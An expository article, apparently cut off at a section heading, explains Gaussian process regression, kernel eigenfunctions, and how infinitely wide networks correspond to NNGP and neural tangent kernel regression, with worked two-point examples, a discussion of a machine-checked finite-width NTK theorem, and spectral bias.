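# Neural networks as Gaussian process regression: what kernel eigenvectors and the neural tangent kernel give, and what they cost

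## What are kernel regression, Gaussian process regression and a kernel's eigenvectors?

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for predicting a number from examples. It matters to the theory of neural networks because, under standard conditions, a trained network with infinitely wide layers makes the same predictions, once one averages over the network's random starting weights. The whole prediction fits on one line:

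f̂(x) = k(x, X) (K + δI)⁻¹ y

The inverse in the middle of the formula is the difficult part. K is a matrix with one row and one column for every training example, so a million examples require inverting a million-by-million matrix, and a different million examples would give a different matrix. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, say that this dependence on the particular dataset drawn makes it difficult to analyze the formula precisely.

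A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The width of a layer is the number of these sums. Gradient descent trains the network by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most steeply reduces the error on the training examples.

### Regression with a kernel

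Regression starts from n training examples, each an input x_i with a real-valued label y_i. The goal is to learn a function f̂ that predicts well at inputs outside the training set. The inputs are drawn from a distribution p(x), called the data distribution. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), a standard textbook, defines the test error (there called generalisation error) as the loss averaged over p(x). For squared loss and a true function f, this is ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² p(x) dx. A low error on the training examples is weak evidence of a low test error, because a lookup table that stores the training labels has zero training error.

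Predicting a function's value at a new input requires an assumption about how its values at different inputs are related. Kernel regression and Gaussian process regression express this assumption as a kernel, a function K(x, x') that scores the similarity of two inputs. A common example is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x'|²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and is close to 0 for inputs several length-scales ℓ apart. For n training inputs, the kernel matrix K is the n-by-n matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j).

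A similarity score K is a kernel only if it is symmetric and the sum Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) is never negative, for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n. Equivalently, no kernel matrix has a negative eigenvalue. The inputs can be almost anything. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) mentions kernels on strings, graphs and molecular fingerprints, as well as the kernels that arise from wide neural networks.

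### From a prior over functions to a prediction

A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, the kernel K(x, x'), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'), determines the whole distribution. The sum above is the variance of Σ c_i f(x_i), which is why a kernel must satisfy the condition on it. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing which functions are plausible before seeing any data. For instance, random draws with the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, while Matérn kernels give rougher draws.

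Suppose that each label is a noisy value of the function, y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, with independent Gaussian noise of variance δ. The n labels then have covariance matrix K + δI, where I is the identity matrix, because the noise adds δ to each label's variance and doesn't change the covariances between different labels. For a test input x, the covariances between f(x) and the n labels form the row k(x, X) = (K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n)).

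The prediction follows from one trick. Look for weights w such that the leftover f(x) − wᵀy is uncorrelated with every label. Its covariance with the labels is k(x, X) − wᵀ(K + δI), which vanishes when wᵀ = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated implies independent, so learning the labels changes nothing about the leftover, which still has mean zero. Given the labels, f(x) is therefore Gaussian with

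mean: k(x, X) (K + δI)⁻¹ y

variance: K(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + δI)⁻¹ k(X, x)

where k(X, x) is the same row written as a column. These are the posterior mean and the posterior variance, and the posterior mean is the formula at the top of the section. One can also write it as Σ α_i K(x_i, x) with α = (K + δI)⁻¹y: a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. The variance does not contain y at all. It depends only on where the inputs lie, so with the kernel and δ held fixed the error bars stay just as narrow when the labels flatly contradict the prior.

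Kernel ridge regression arrives at the same prediction without any probability. It looks for the function that minimises

Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + δ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ is a measure of size that comes from the kernel and grows as functions get rougher. For a sum of bumps f = Σ a_i K(·, x_i), its square is Σ a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j). The minimiser must be a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, since any component orthogonal to those bumps raises the penalty and leaves the values at the training inputs where they were. What remains is to minimise |y − Kα|² + δαᵀKα over n numbers. Setting the derivative to zero gives K(K + δI)α = Ky, which α = (K + δI)⁻¹y solves.

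So the ridge δ can be read either as the variance of the label noise or as the weight on the roughness penalty. (Some papers divide the squared error by n, which makes their regularisation constant δ/n.) A quick explanation for the agreement is that the ridge objective is the negative log of the posterior density, up to a factor and a constant, and a Gaussian's mean is at its peak, so the function that minimises the objective is the posterior mean. That argument is only heuristic when the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. In that case a random draw from the Gaussian process also has infinite ‖f‖ with probability one, so the penalty rules out the functions that the prior generates. Kanagawa and colleagues give a better account, in which both methods project the unknown value f(x) onto what the training data span, in two spaces with identical geometry. Under suitable conditions,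 the random draws belong to a slightly larger space of the same kind. Kanagawa and colleagues credit the equivalence to a 1970 paper by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba.

These methods are older than their connection to neural networks, which dates from the 1990s. The textbook's chapter *Regression* traces the basic theory to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, with related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele from 1880, and geostatisticians have long used the method under the name of kriging. Radford Neal showed that a large class of networks converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, and Williams and Rasmussen then took up the method in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*. Bayesian inference over a network's weights required approximations or Monte Carlo sampling, whereas a few matrix operations gave the exact answer for a Gaussian process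 with a given kernel.

The method also predicts well on real problems. In one test in *Regression*, the task is to predict the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. The squared error of Gaussian process regression was 1.1% of the variance of the labels, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a model based on rigid-body physics. Inverting the kernel matrix exactly is difficult with all 44,484 training examples, so the 1.1% figure comes from an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

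### Two training points, worked by hand

With two training examples one can watch the inverse at work. Let the two inputs have similarity 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, let the labels be 1 and −1, and let a test input have similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.3 to the second:

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], y = (1, −1), k(x, X) = (0.8, 0.3)

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here K(1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) and K(1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5), so the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Because the labels (1, −1) are the second eigenvector, multiplying them by K⁻¹ divides them by 0.5. This gives the weights α = (2, −2) and the prediction 0.8·2 − 0.3·2 = 1.0. A ridge of δ = 0.5 raises the divisor to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the weights become (1, −1) and the prediction drops to 0.5.

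Labels along the other eigenvector lose less to the same ridge:

| Labels | Eigenvalue | Prediction, δ = 0 | Prediction, δ = 0.5 | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pattern holds for any n. Write μ_i for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and u_i for its unit-length eigenvectors, and split the labels into components, y = Σ γ_i u_i. The inverse divides each γ_i by μ_i + δ. The fitted values at the training inputs are then Σ γ_i μ_i/(μ_i + δ) u_i, so regression keeps the fraction μ_i/(μ_i + δ) of each component. The fractions sum to the effective number of parameters in the fit, which is 1.25 out of a possible 2 in the example. For most kernels used in practice, the large eigenvalues belong to slowly varying eigenvectors, so the ridge mostly removes rapid variation. In the two-point example, the eigenvector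 with the larger eigenvalue is (1, 1), which is constant, and the other is (1, −1), which changes sign.

Dividing by a small eigenvalue also makes the solution sensitive to errors in the labels. If the two training inputs had similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues would be 1.9 and 0.1, and the weights for labels (1, −1) without a ridge would be (10, −10). An error of 0.1 in each label, in opposite directions, would then shift each weight by 1, compared with 0.2 when the similarity is 0.5. The fitted function must change steeply between two nearly identical inputs with different labels, unless a ridge allows it to miss those labels.

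The kernel also affects how much of the variation in the data counts as noise. In an experiment in *Regression*, the data came from a process with length-scale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. With the length-scale fixed too short, at 0.3, the best-fitting noise level was 0.00005, because the function was flexible enough to fit every point closely. With the length-scale fixed at 3, the best-fitting noise level was 0.89, and most of the variation counted as noise.

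### Eigenfunctions and the data distribution

The eigenvectors u_i belong to one training set. To describe the kernel itself, one replaces the sum over training inputs by an average over the data distribution. A function φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ, if

∫ K(x, x') φ(x) p(x) dx = λ φ(x')

In words: average the kernel against φ over the data and φ comes back, rescaled by λ. One can choose the eigenfunctions so that ∫ φ_i(x) φ_j(x) p(x) dx is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, and number them from the largest eigenvalue down. Mercer's theorem then rebuilds the kernel from them:

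K(x, x') = Σ λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x')

A draw from the Gaussian process is therefore a sum Σ c_i φ_i(x), where the coefficients c_i are independent Gaussians with variance λ_i. So Gaussian process regression is Bayesian linear regression with the eigenfunctions, usually infinitely many, as inputs. Under the prior, eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues probably have small coefficients. The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on p(x) as well as on the kernel, so these differ between photographs and random noise even when the kernel is the same.

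Rasmussen and Williams give an exact solution for the squared exponential kernel in one dimension with Gaussian inputs. Its eigenfunctions are polynomials times a bell curve. The first never crosses zero, the second crosses once, and the third twice. Each eigenvalue is a constant fraction of the one before, about 45% for inputs with standard deviation 0.5 and a length-scale of about 0.41. The eigenvalues of rougher kernels decay more slowly. For inputs spread uniformly over an interval, a process whose draws are r times differentiable (in the mean-square sense) has eigenvalues that fall like i^−(2r+2).

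The speed of this decay determines how much data regression needs to learn each eigenfunction. If we ignore random variation in the training sample and replace the sum of squared errors over the training set with n times the average squared error over the distribution, regression recovers a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + δ/n) of the target's i-th coefficient. It recovers half of the coefficient when n = δ/λ_i. In the example above, with δ = 0.1, that takes roughly 230 examples for the tenth eigenfunction and about 670,000 for the twentieth.

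The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K estimate the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. Approximating the integral in the eigenfunction equation by an average over the n training inputs gives the eigenvector equation for K, so μ_i/n estimates λ_i, and √n times the j-th entry of u_i estimates φ_i(x_j). For the two-point matrix, the estimated eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. The Nyström method extends the eigenfunction estimates to other inputs with the formula φ_i(x) ≈ (√n/μ_i) k(x, X)u_i. For the second eigenvector and the test input above, it gives 1.0, which equals the prediction without a ridge because the labels (1, −1) are the estimated values of the second eigenfunction at the two training inputs.

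A training set of n points gives only n eigenvectors, while the kernel generally has infinitely many eigenfunctions. The eigenvectors also change from one training set to another, whereas the eigenfunctions are fixed. For any fixed i, μ_i/n converges to λ_i as n grows, but at a given n we should expect better estimates of the large eigenvalues than of the small ones. Part of the error is systematic. On average, the sum of the k largest values of μ_i/n is at least the sum of the k largest true eigenvalues, and the sum of the remaining values is at most the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Errors in the small eigenvalues are a problem for regression with little or no ridge, because the matrix inverse magnifies the components with small eigenvalues.

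Researchers are still working on this gap. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (2024) gives an estimator of the moments of the true spectrum (sums of powers of the eigenvalues) that is unbiased at any finite sample size. Taking roots of those moments to approximate the largest eigenvalue reintroduces some bias. *Higher-order spectral perturbation expansions II* (2026) still calls relating the spectrum of a kernel matrix to that of the kernel under the data distribution a fundamental problem, and notes that many applications involve eigenvalues that repeat many times and eigenfunctions with no common bound.

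## How does a very wide neural network turn into Gaussian process regression?

Two results connect wide networks to Gaussian process regression, but they use different kernels and generally give different predictions. Before training, a very wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Bayesian inference with this process as the prior is Gaussian process regression with that kernel. Training a wide network by gradient descent also leads to a kernel regression prediction, but with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similarly the outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

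### Random weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = b + Σ a_j g(z_j(x)), where z_j(x) = c_j + w_j · x

Here g is the fixed nonlinear function, for example the ReLU, g(z) = max(z, 0). Draw every weight and bias independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. Give the biases variance σ_b², the output weights a_j variance σ_w²/N, and the entries of w_j variance σ_w²/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. At any one input, the output is then a bias plus a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. (Without the 1/N in the variance, the sum would grow without limit.)

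The vector version of the theorem covers the outputs at several inputs together. They become jointly Gaussian for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. The mean is zero and the covariance is

K(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[g(z(x)) g(z(x'))]

where the average runs over the random weights of a single hidden unit. This is the result of Radford Neal's from the 1990s. In 1997 Christopher Williams worked out the kernel explicitly for two choices of g, the error function and a Gaussian bump.

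Neal suspected that deeper networks would behave in the same way, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, worked out how. Two units in the same layer apply separate random weights to the same incoming signals, so the covariance between their sums is zero. In the limit these sums are jointly Gaussian, and zero covariance then means independence. The next layer therefore again adds up many independent terms, and the argument repeats. Write K_0 for the covariance of the sums z_j that enter the first hidden layer, and K_l for the covariance after l hidden layers:

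K_0(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x')/d

K_l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[g(u) g(v)]

Here u and v are the sums that enter a unit of hidden layer l at the inputs x and x'. The pair (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero, and K_{l−1} gives its variances and covariance. So for an infinitely wide network of any depth, we can compute the kernel for each pair of inputs through a short chain of two-dimensional integrals, without sampling weights.

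For the ReLU the integral has a closed form. Let s_u and s_v be the standard deviations of u and v, and let ψ be the angle whose cosine is their correlation. Then

K_l(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) s_u s_v [sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ]

This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul designed to imitate a deep network and published in 2009. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) points out that Cho and Saul's recursion is correct but their argument for it is invalid, because they applied a feature map to its own output, which need not have the same dimension as the input.

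For example, suppose σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 2, and two inputs are at an angle of 60 degrees, scaled so that K_0(x, x) = 1. Their initial similarity is K_0(x, x') = 0.5, the same as in the two-point example of the previous section. Then sin ψ = 0.866 and (π − ψ) cos ψ = 1.047, so one hidden layer gives K_1(x, x') = 1.913/π = 0.609. Each input's similarity to itself stays at 1. A second hidden layer gives 0.684 and a third gives 0.738.

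Depth therefore makes this kernel vary less across inputs. The two eigenvalues of the kernel matrix go from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.74 and 0.26 after three hidden layers, so labels that differ between the two inputs are harder to fit. Lee and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, the similarity of every pair of inputs approaches that of identical inputs as depth goes to infinity. In that limit, the kernel no longer distinguishes inputs.

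### All layers finite at once

In the argument above, the first hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. In a real network every layer has finite width, so the signals that reach the second hidden layer are not exactly Gaussian. Small departures from the limit in one layer could change what the next layer converges to.

A second derivation, in an appendix by Lee and colleagues, makes it easier to see why this doesn't happen. If the activations of one layer are held fixed, the sums in the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because they are linear combinations of Gaussian weights. Their covariance is σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average of g(z_j(x)) g(z_j(x')) over the N units of the previous layer. A finite network is thus a Gaussian process with a random kernel. The variance of an average over N units shrinks like 1/N, so as the layers widen, the kernel converges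 to the deterministic one given by the recursion.

Matthews and colleagues proved the full statement, in which all hidden layers widen together, possibly at very different rates. At finite width, the terms in each sum are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof therefore uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. The nonlinearity g must be continuous and satisfy |g(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m. The ReLU and the sigmoid satisfy this condition, but an exponential does not. The theorem applies to any countable set of inputs, so it doesn't establish that properties such as continuity or differentiability carry over to the limit.

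They also simulated the convergence. For each architecture, they passed 10 inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. The distance between the two distributions fell as the networks widened. At a given width, the distance was larger for deeper networks, so a deep network needs more width to get equally close to the Gaussian process.

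### From the prior to a Bayesian prediction

Conditioning on the training labels turns this prior into a prediction. The probability of the labels depends on the weights only through the function values f(x_i), so replacing the prior over weights with the prior over functions gives the same posterior over functions. That prior is Gaussian, and the posterior mean is k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y from the previous section, with the NNGP kernel. The formula for the posterior variance also carries over with this kernel.

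Ordinary training does not compute this posterior, but Ringel and colleagues describe a version of training that does. Add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, add Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent, and let the process run until it reaches equilibrium. It then visits each setting θ of the weights with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. Choose the loss

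L(θ) = ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + T Σ θ_p²/(2σ_p²)

where σ_p² is the prior variance of weight θ_p. Dividing by T and exponentiating gives a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance T, multiplied by the Gaussian prior over weights. That product is the Bayesian posterior, up to normalisation, and the ridge δ equals T.

Matthews and colleagues checked this result on small networks by sampling the posterior of networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. They found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five of six small datasets. On one dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

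### Gradient descent and the tangent kernel

Ordinary gradient descent has no injected noise and no prior. Let θ be the list of all the weights, let the loss be ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)², and take the steps to be so small that training is a continuous flow in time t. Each weight changes at the rate

dθ_p/dt = −Σ_i (∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p) (f(x_i) − y_i)

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(dθ_p/dt). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

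df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where Θ(x, x') = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x')/∂θ_p)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It is an inner product of two gradients, so it satisfies the conditions for a kernel automatically. If f now stands for the vector of outputs at the training inputs and Θ for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between them, the equation reads

df/dt = −Θ(f − y)

This is exact for a network of any size, but it isn't much use yet because Θ depends on the weights, which change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that in the infinite-width limit it converges at initialisation to a fixed function that doesn't depend on the weights, and stays constant during training.

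### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows the mechanism. Move the scaling out of the weights and into the formula, f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_j g(w_j · x), so that the individual weights are of order 1. Taking the derivatives gives

Θ(x, x') = (1/N) Σ_j [g(w_j · x) g(w_j · x') + a_j² g'(w_j · x) g'(w_j · x') (x · x')]

This is an average over N independent units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value as N grows, with random deviations of order 1/√N.

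Training hardly changes the kernel Θ. Every derivative of f contains the factor 1/√N, so each weight moves by order 1/√N over all of training. Each term in the average then changes by order 1/√N, and so does Θ. The output can still change by order 1, because gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that reduce the loss, and N shifts of size 1/√N, each multiplied by a derivative of size 1/√N, add up to a change of order 1. In a layer of 10,000 units, each weight might move by about 1% of its size, and the kernel by a similar fraction, while the network goes from random outputs to fitting the training labels.

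Another way to put this is that the network becomes linear in its weights. If the weights barely move, the first-order expansion

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + Σ_p (∂f(x; θ_0)/∂θ_p)(θ_p − θ_{0,p})

around the initial weights θ_0 describes the network throughout training. The function remains nonlinear in x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that with a small enough learning rate, the path of the real network stays within a distance of order 1/√N of the path of this linear model. They also measured the movement in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, which they trained on 128 handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps. The relative change of the first and last weight matrices fell like 1/√N as the networks widened, and that of the matrices in between fell like 1/N. The kernel's own change was closer to 1/N than to the guaranteed 1/√N.

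Researchers call this kind of training the kernel regime, or lazy training. Its drawback is that the hidden units keep essentially the features they had at random initialisation. Jacot and colleagues note that the lower layers still learn, because many vanishingly small changes together affect the output. But the kernel never adapts to the task, so the regime cannot describe feature learning, as Huang and Deng (2026) stress in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

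For deep networks the limiting kernel follows a recursion that runs alongside the one for the NNGP kernel:

Θ_0(x, x') = K_0(x, x')

Θ_l(x, x') = K_l(x, x') + Θ_{l−1}(x, x') · σ_w² E[g'(u) g'(v)]

with the same Gaussian pair (u, v) as before. The term K_l comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training everything below it. For the ReLU, g' is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so E[g'(u) g'(v)] is the probability that u and v are both positive, which equals (π − ψ)/2π.

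In the example with two inputs at 60 degrees, that probability is 1/3. One hidden layer then gives Θ_1(x, x') = 0.609 + 0.5 · 2 · (1/3) = 0.942, and Θ_1(x, x) = 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing the first value by the second gives a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.61 under the NNGP kernel, so training the first layer as well as the last makes the two inputs less similar.

### Solving the equation

With Θ constant, df/dt = −Θ(f − y) is a linear differential equation, and its solution is

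f_t(X) = y + e^{−Θt} (f_0(X) − y)

where f_0 is the function that the network computes before training. Along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue μ, the error shrinks like e^{−μt}. In the two-point example the eigenvalues are 2.94, for labels that agree, and 1.06, for labels of opposite sign. By time t = 1, training has removed 95% of the first kind of error and 65% of the second. Stopping early therefore acts much like a ridge. It keeps the fraction 1 − e^{−μt} of a component where the ridge keeps μ/(μ + δ), and both mainly suppress the components with small eigenvalues.

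The output at a test input x follows by inserting this solution into the equation for df(x)/dt and integrating over time. If training runs forever,

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f_0(X))

The inverse exists whenever Θ has no zero eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues proved that Θ has none when the inputs lie on the unit sphere and the network has at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial nonlinearity.

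### What the random initial function leaves behind

Rearranging the solution separates the part that depends on the labels from the part that does not:

f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y + [f_0(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹f_0(X)]

The first term is the mean prediction of Gaussian process regression with the NTK and no ridge. The bracket is what remains of the random initial function f_0. It equals the error made when kernel regression predicts f_0(x) from the values of f_0 at the training inputs. This error is zero at a training input and can be as large as f_0 far from the data.

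Since f_0 has mean zero, the bracket averages to zero over random initialisations, so the equivalence holds for the average over many trained networks. A single network, even an infinitely wide one, gives the kernel prediction plus a random function. Creating the hidden units in identical pairs with opposite output weights also removes the bracket, because it makes f_0 zero everywhere.

It is tempting to train several networks from different random weights and read the spread of their predictions as a Bayesian error bar. In general that is wrong. The spread is the variance of the bracket. With the shorthand q = Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹, it equals

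K(x, x) − 2q K(X, x) + q K qᵀ

This expression contains both kernels. The NNGP kernel K describes how the initial functions vary, and the NTK Θ determines how training corrects them. The expression would reduce to the posterior variance for Θ if the initial functions also varied according to Θ, or to the posterior variance for K if the corrections also used K. Lee and colleagues found that the actual mixture is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

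The smallest possible example already shows the difference. Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer, one training input with label 1, and a test input at 60 degrees to it:

| | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, NNGP kernel | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Networks after gradient descent | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Bayesian posterior, NTK as prior covariance | 0.47 | 1.56 |

The variance over trained networks is never smaller than the NNGP posterior variance. The previous section derived the posterior by choosing the weights that leave a remainder uncorrelated with the labels, and those weights also minimise the variance of the remainder. Any other weights, including q, leave a remainder with at least as much variance. In this example the two variances are close, while the NTK posterior variance is more than twice as large.

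One exception is when only the last layer is trained. The tangent kernel is then the NNGP kernel, and each trained network is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior without label noise. Lee and colleagues note another exception in networks with no nonlinearity and no biases, where the two kernels are proportional.

### How the architecture enters

The same argument applies to other architectures, but the kernel changes. The argument requires a sum of many independent random terms, and the architecture determines which part of the network supplies them. In a fully connected layer, the hidden units supply these terms.

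A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, applying the same weights at every position, so the signals at different positions are not independent. But each filter's output forms a separate channel, and different channels have independent weights. The central limit theorem therefore applies to the sum over channels. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) established the Gaussian process limit as the number of channels goes to infinity in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*. The recursion now has to track the covariance between every position in one image and every position in the other, averaged at each layer over the filter's window.

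Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence in proportions that depend on the input. Each layer has several heads, which run this computation in parallel with separate weights. The outputs of a head all share the same random proportions, so making the head wider may not average that randomness away. In 2020, Jiri Hron and colleagues instead took the number of heads to infinity. Greg Yang's general result covers, according to its title, feedforward or recurrent networks "of any architecture". *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), an empirical study, cites Yang's result alongside separate results for convolutional and graph networks.

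In this limit, the architecture affects the prediction only through the kernel, so comparing two architectures means comparing their kernels and the spectra of those kernels.

### The conditions

The gradient descent result depends on several conditions, and some are easier to relax than others.

- The output must scale like 1/√N times a sum over units of order 1. If one divides by N instead, with a matching learning rate, the weights have to move much further to fit the data and the kernel changes during training, which gives a different infinite-width limit. Whether the factor 1/√N sits in the formula or in the variance of the initial weights doesn't matter, as long as one adjusts the learning rates to the width.
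- The loss is the squared error. With other losses the kernel still freezes, provided the total push that training gives to the outputs stays bounded, but the equation for f is no longer linear and the matrix formula no longer solves it.
- The steps are small and use the whole training set. With step size η, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ημ, which shrinks the error only if η is below 2/μ. In the two-point example the larger eigenvalue requires η < 0.68.
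- The width goes to infinity while the depth, the training set and the training time stay fixed. Nothing in these theorems covers a dataset that grows along with the network.
- Jacot and colleagues assumed a nonlinearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. They remark that this assumption simplifies the proofs and doesn't seem to be strictly necessary.

### A machine-checked theorem at finite width

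Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a version of the limit theorem with explicit widths, so it specifies how wide a network has to be, which a limit theorem alone does not. Zhu verified it in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof checks against the definitions. The Lean code, produced with the help of AI, has 215 files and about 76,600 lines. Zhu knows of no earlier machine-checked theorem about NTK convergence at finite width.

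The network has two layers of weights, a tanh nonlinearity, 1/√N scaling and biases that stay frozen during training. The hidden units start in pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so the initial function is zero. Let μ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width NTK matrix on the n training inputs. If μ_min is positive and the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 99% over the initial weights (Zhu's formula allows any other level), the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

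Σ (f_t(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ e^{−μ_min t/2} Σ y_i²

at every time t. So the training error goes to zero exponentially fast.

The proof first shows that the random kernel of the finite network is close enough to its infinite-width value for its smallest eigenvalue to be at least μ_min/2. The next step is harder because three conditions depend on one another. The kernel changes little if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error decays quickly, and the error decays quickly if the kernel changes little. To resolve this, Zhu considers the first moment at which the weights would have moved too far. Up to that moment the kernel is still close to its initial value, so the error has been decaying and the total movement is less than the limit, which means the weights never reach it. Informal proofs usually pass over this step quickly, and the version that Zhu first submitted for review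 still assumed the bound on the movement.

The widths that come out are enormous. Making the initial kernel accurate takes about 2 × 10⁸ units for 16 training points. Keeping it in place takes far more. For inputs of length at most 1 and labels of typical size 1, Zhu's definitions work out to the condition

N > (672 n²/μ_min²)²

For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, Zhu estimates μ_min at 0.048 to 0.066. With μ_min = 0.05, the condition gives a width of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ units. Zhu's own figures are 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units for these 16 inputs, and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions.

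The theorem shows that a width of 10¹⁵ units is sufficient for the kernel regime, but not that it is necessary. The number comes from a chain of worst-case inequalities, each with some slack, and the final condition raises the accumulated slack to a high power. Zhu shows how much a single inequality can matter. A standard bound requires 400,108 units to guarantee that the initial kernel matrix for 16 points is within 0.3 of its expected value. A sharper estimate of the variance in the same bound lowers this to about 8,900, with no change to the network or its behaviour.

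The theorem is also narrower than the full correspondence. It assumes that μ_min is positive, which Lean does not verify for any particular distribution of weights, and it excludes the ReLU. More importantly, it covers only the error on the training set, not predictions at new inputs. Those require a bound on the gap between the network and its linear approximation. Zhu's Lean code contains such a bound, of order 1/√N, but its hypotheses include the decay of the training error, and Zhu has not yet joined the two results. The two results also measure distances between weight vectors differently. In the main theorem's norm, which depends only on the unit that moves furthest, the standard argument for the linear approximation gives an error bound that grows like √N.

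Experiments suggest that networks many orders of magnitude narrower than those in Zhu's theorem can behave this way. Lee and colleagues found that real networks of practical size closely matched their linear approximations.

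## What do a kernel's eigenvectors reveal about a network architecture?

In the kernel regime, a wide network learns each eigenvector of its kernel independently of the others, at a rate determined by the corresponding eigenvalue. Two architectures therefore differ in which functions have large eigenvalues. When the data distribution is symmetric enough, one can derive these functions exactly, without a training set or a kernel matrix.

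### Spectral bias

Each gradient step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix by 1 − ημ, where μ is its eigenvalue. If the loss is averaged over the n training examples instead of summed, the factor becomes 1 − ημ/n. Since μ/n estimates the kernel's eigenvalue λ, the error along the corresponding eigenfunction shrinks roughly as e^{−ηλt} over t small steps.

Suppose two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the step size η is 0.1. Reducing an error to 5% of its initial value requires ηλt ≈ 3, which takes about 30 steps for the first component and 3,000 for the second. After 30 steps, the second component still has 97% of its error. Even with η just below the stability limit, which is 2 here, the second component needs about 150 steps.

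This is spectral bias, also called frequency bias when the components learned slowly are the ones that vary rapidly. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) is an early study of it, and *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) linked the learning speed in each direction to the NTK eigenvalues for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The bias is useful when the target lies mostly along the components learned quickly and the label noise along those learned slowly, because stopping early then fits the target and little of the noise. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomly changing half the labels. Accuracy on clean test images rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

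### Why rotation symmetry fixes the eigenfunctions

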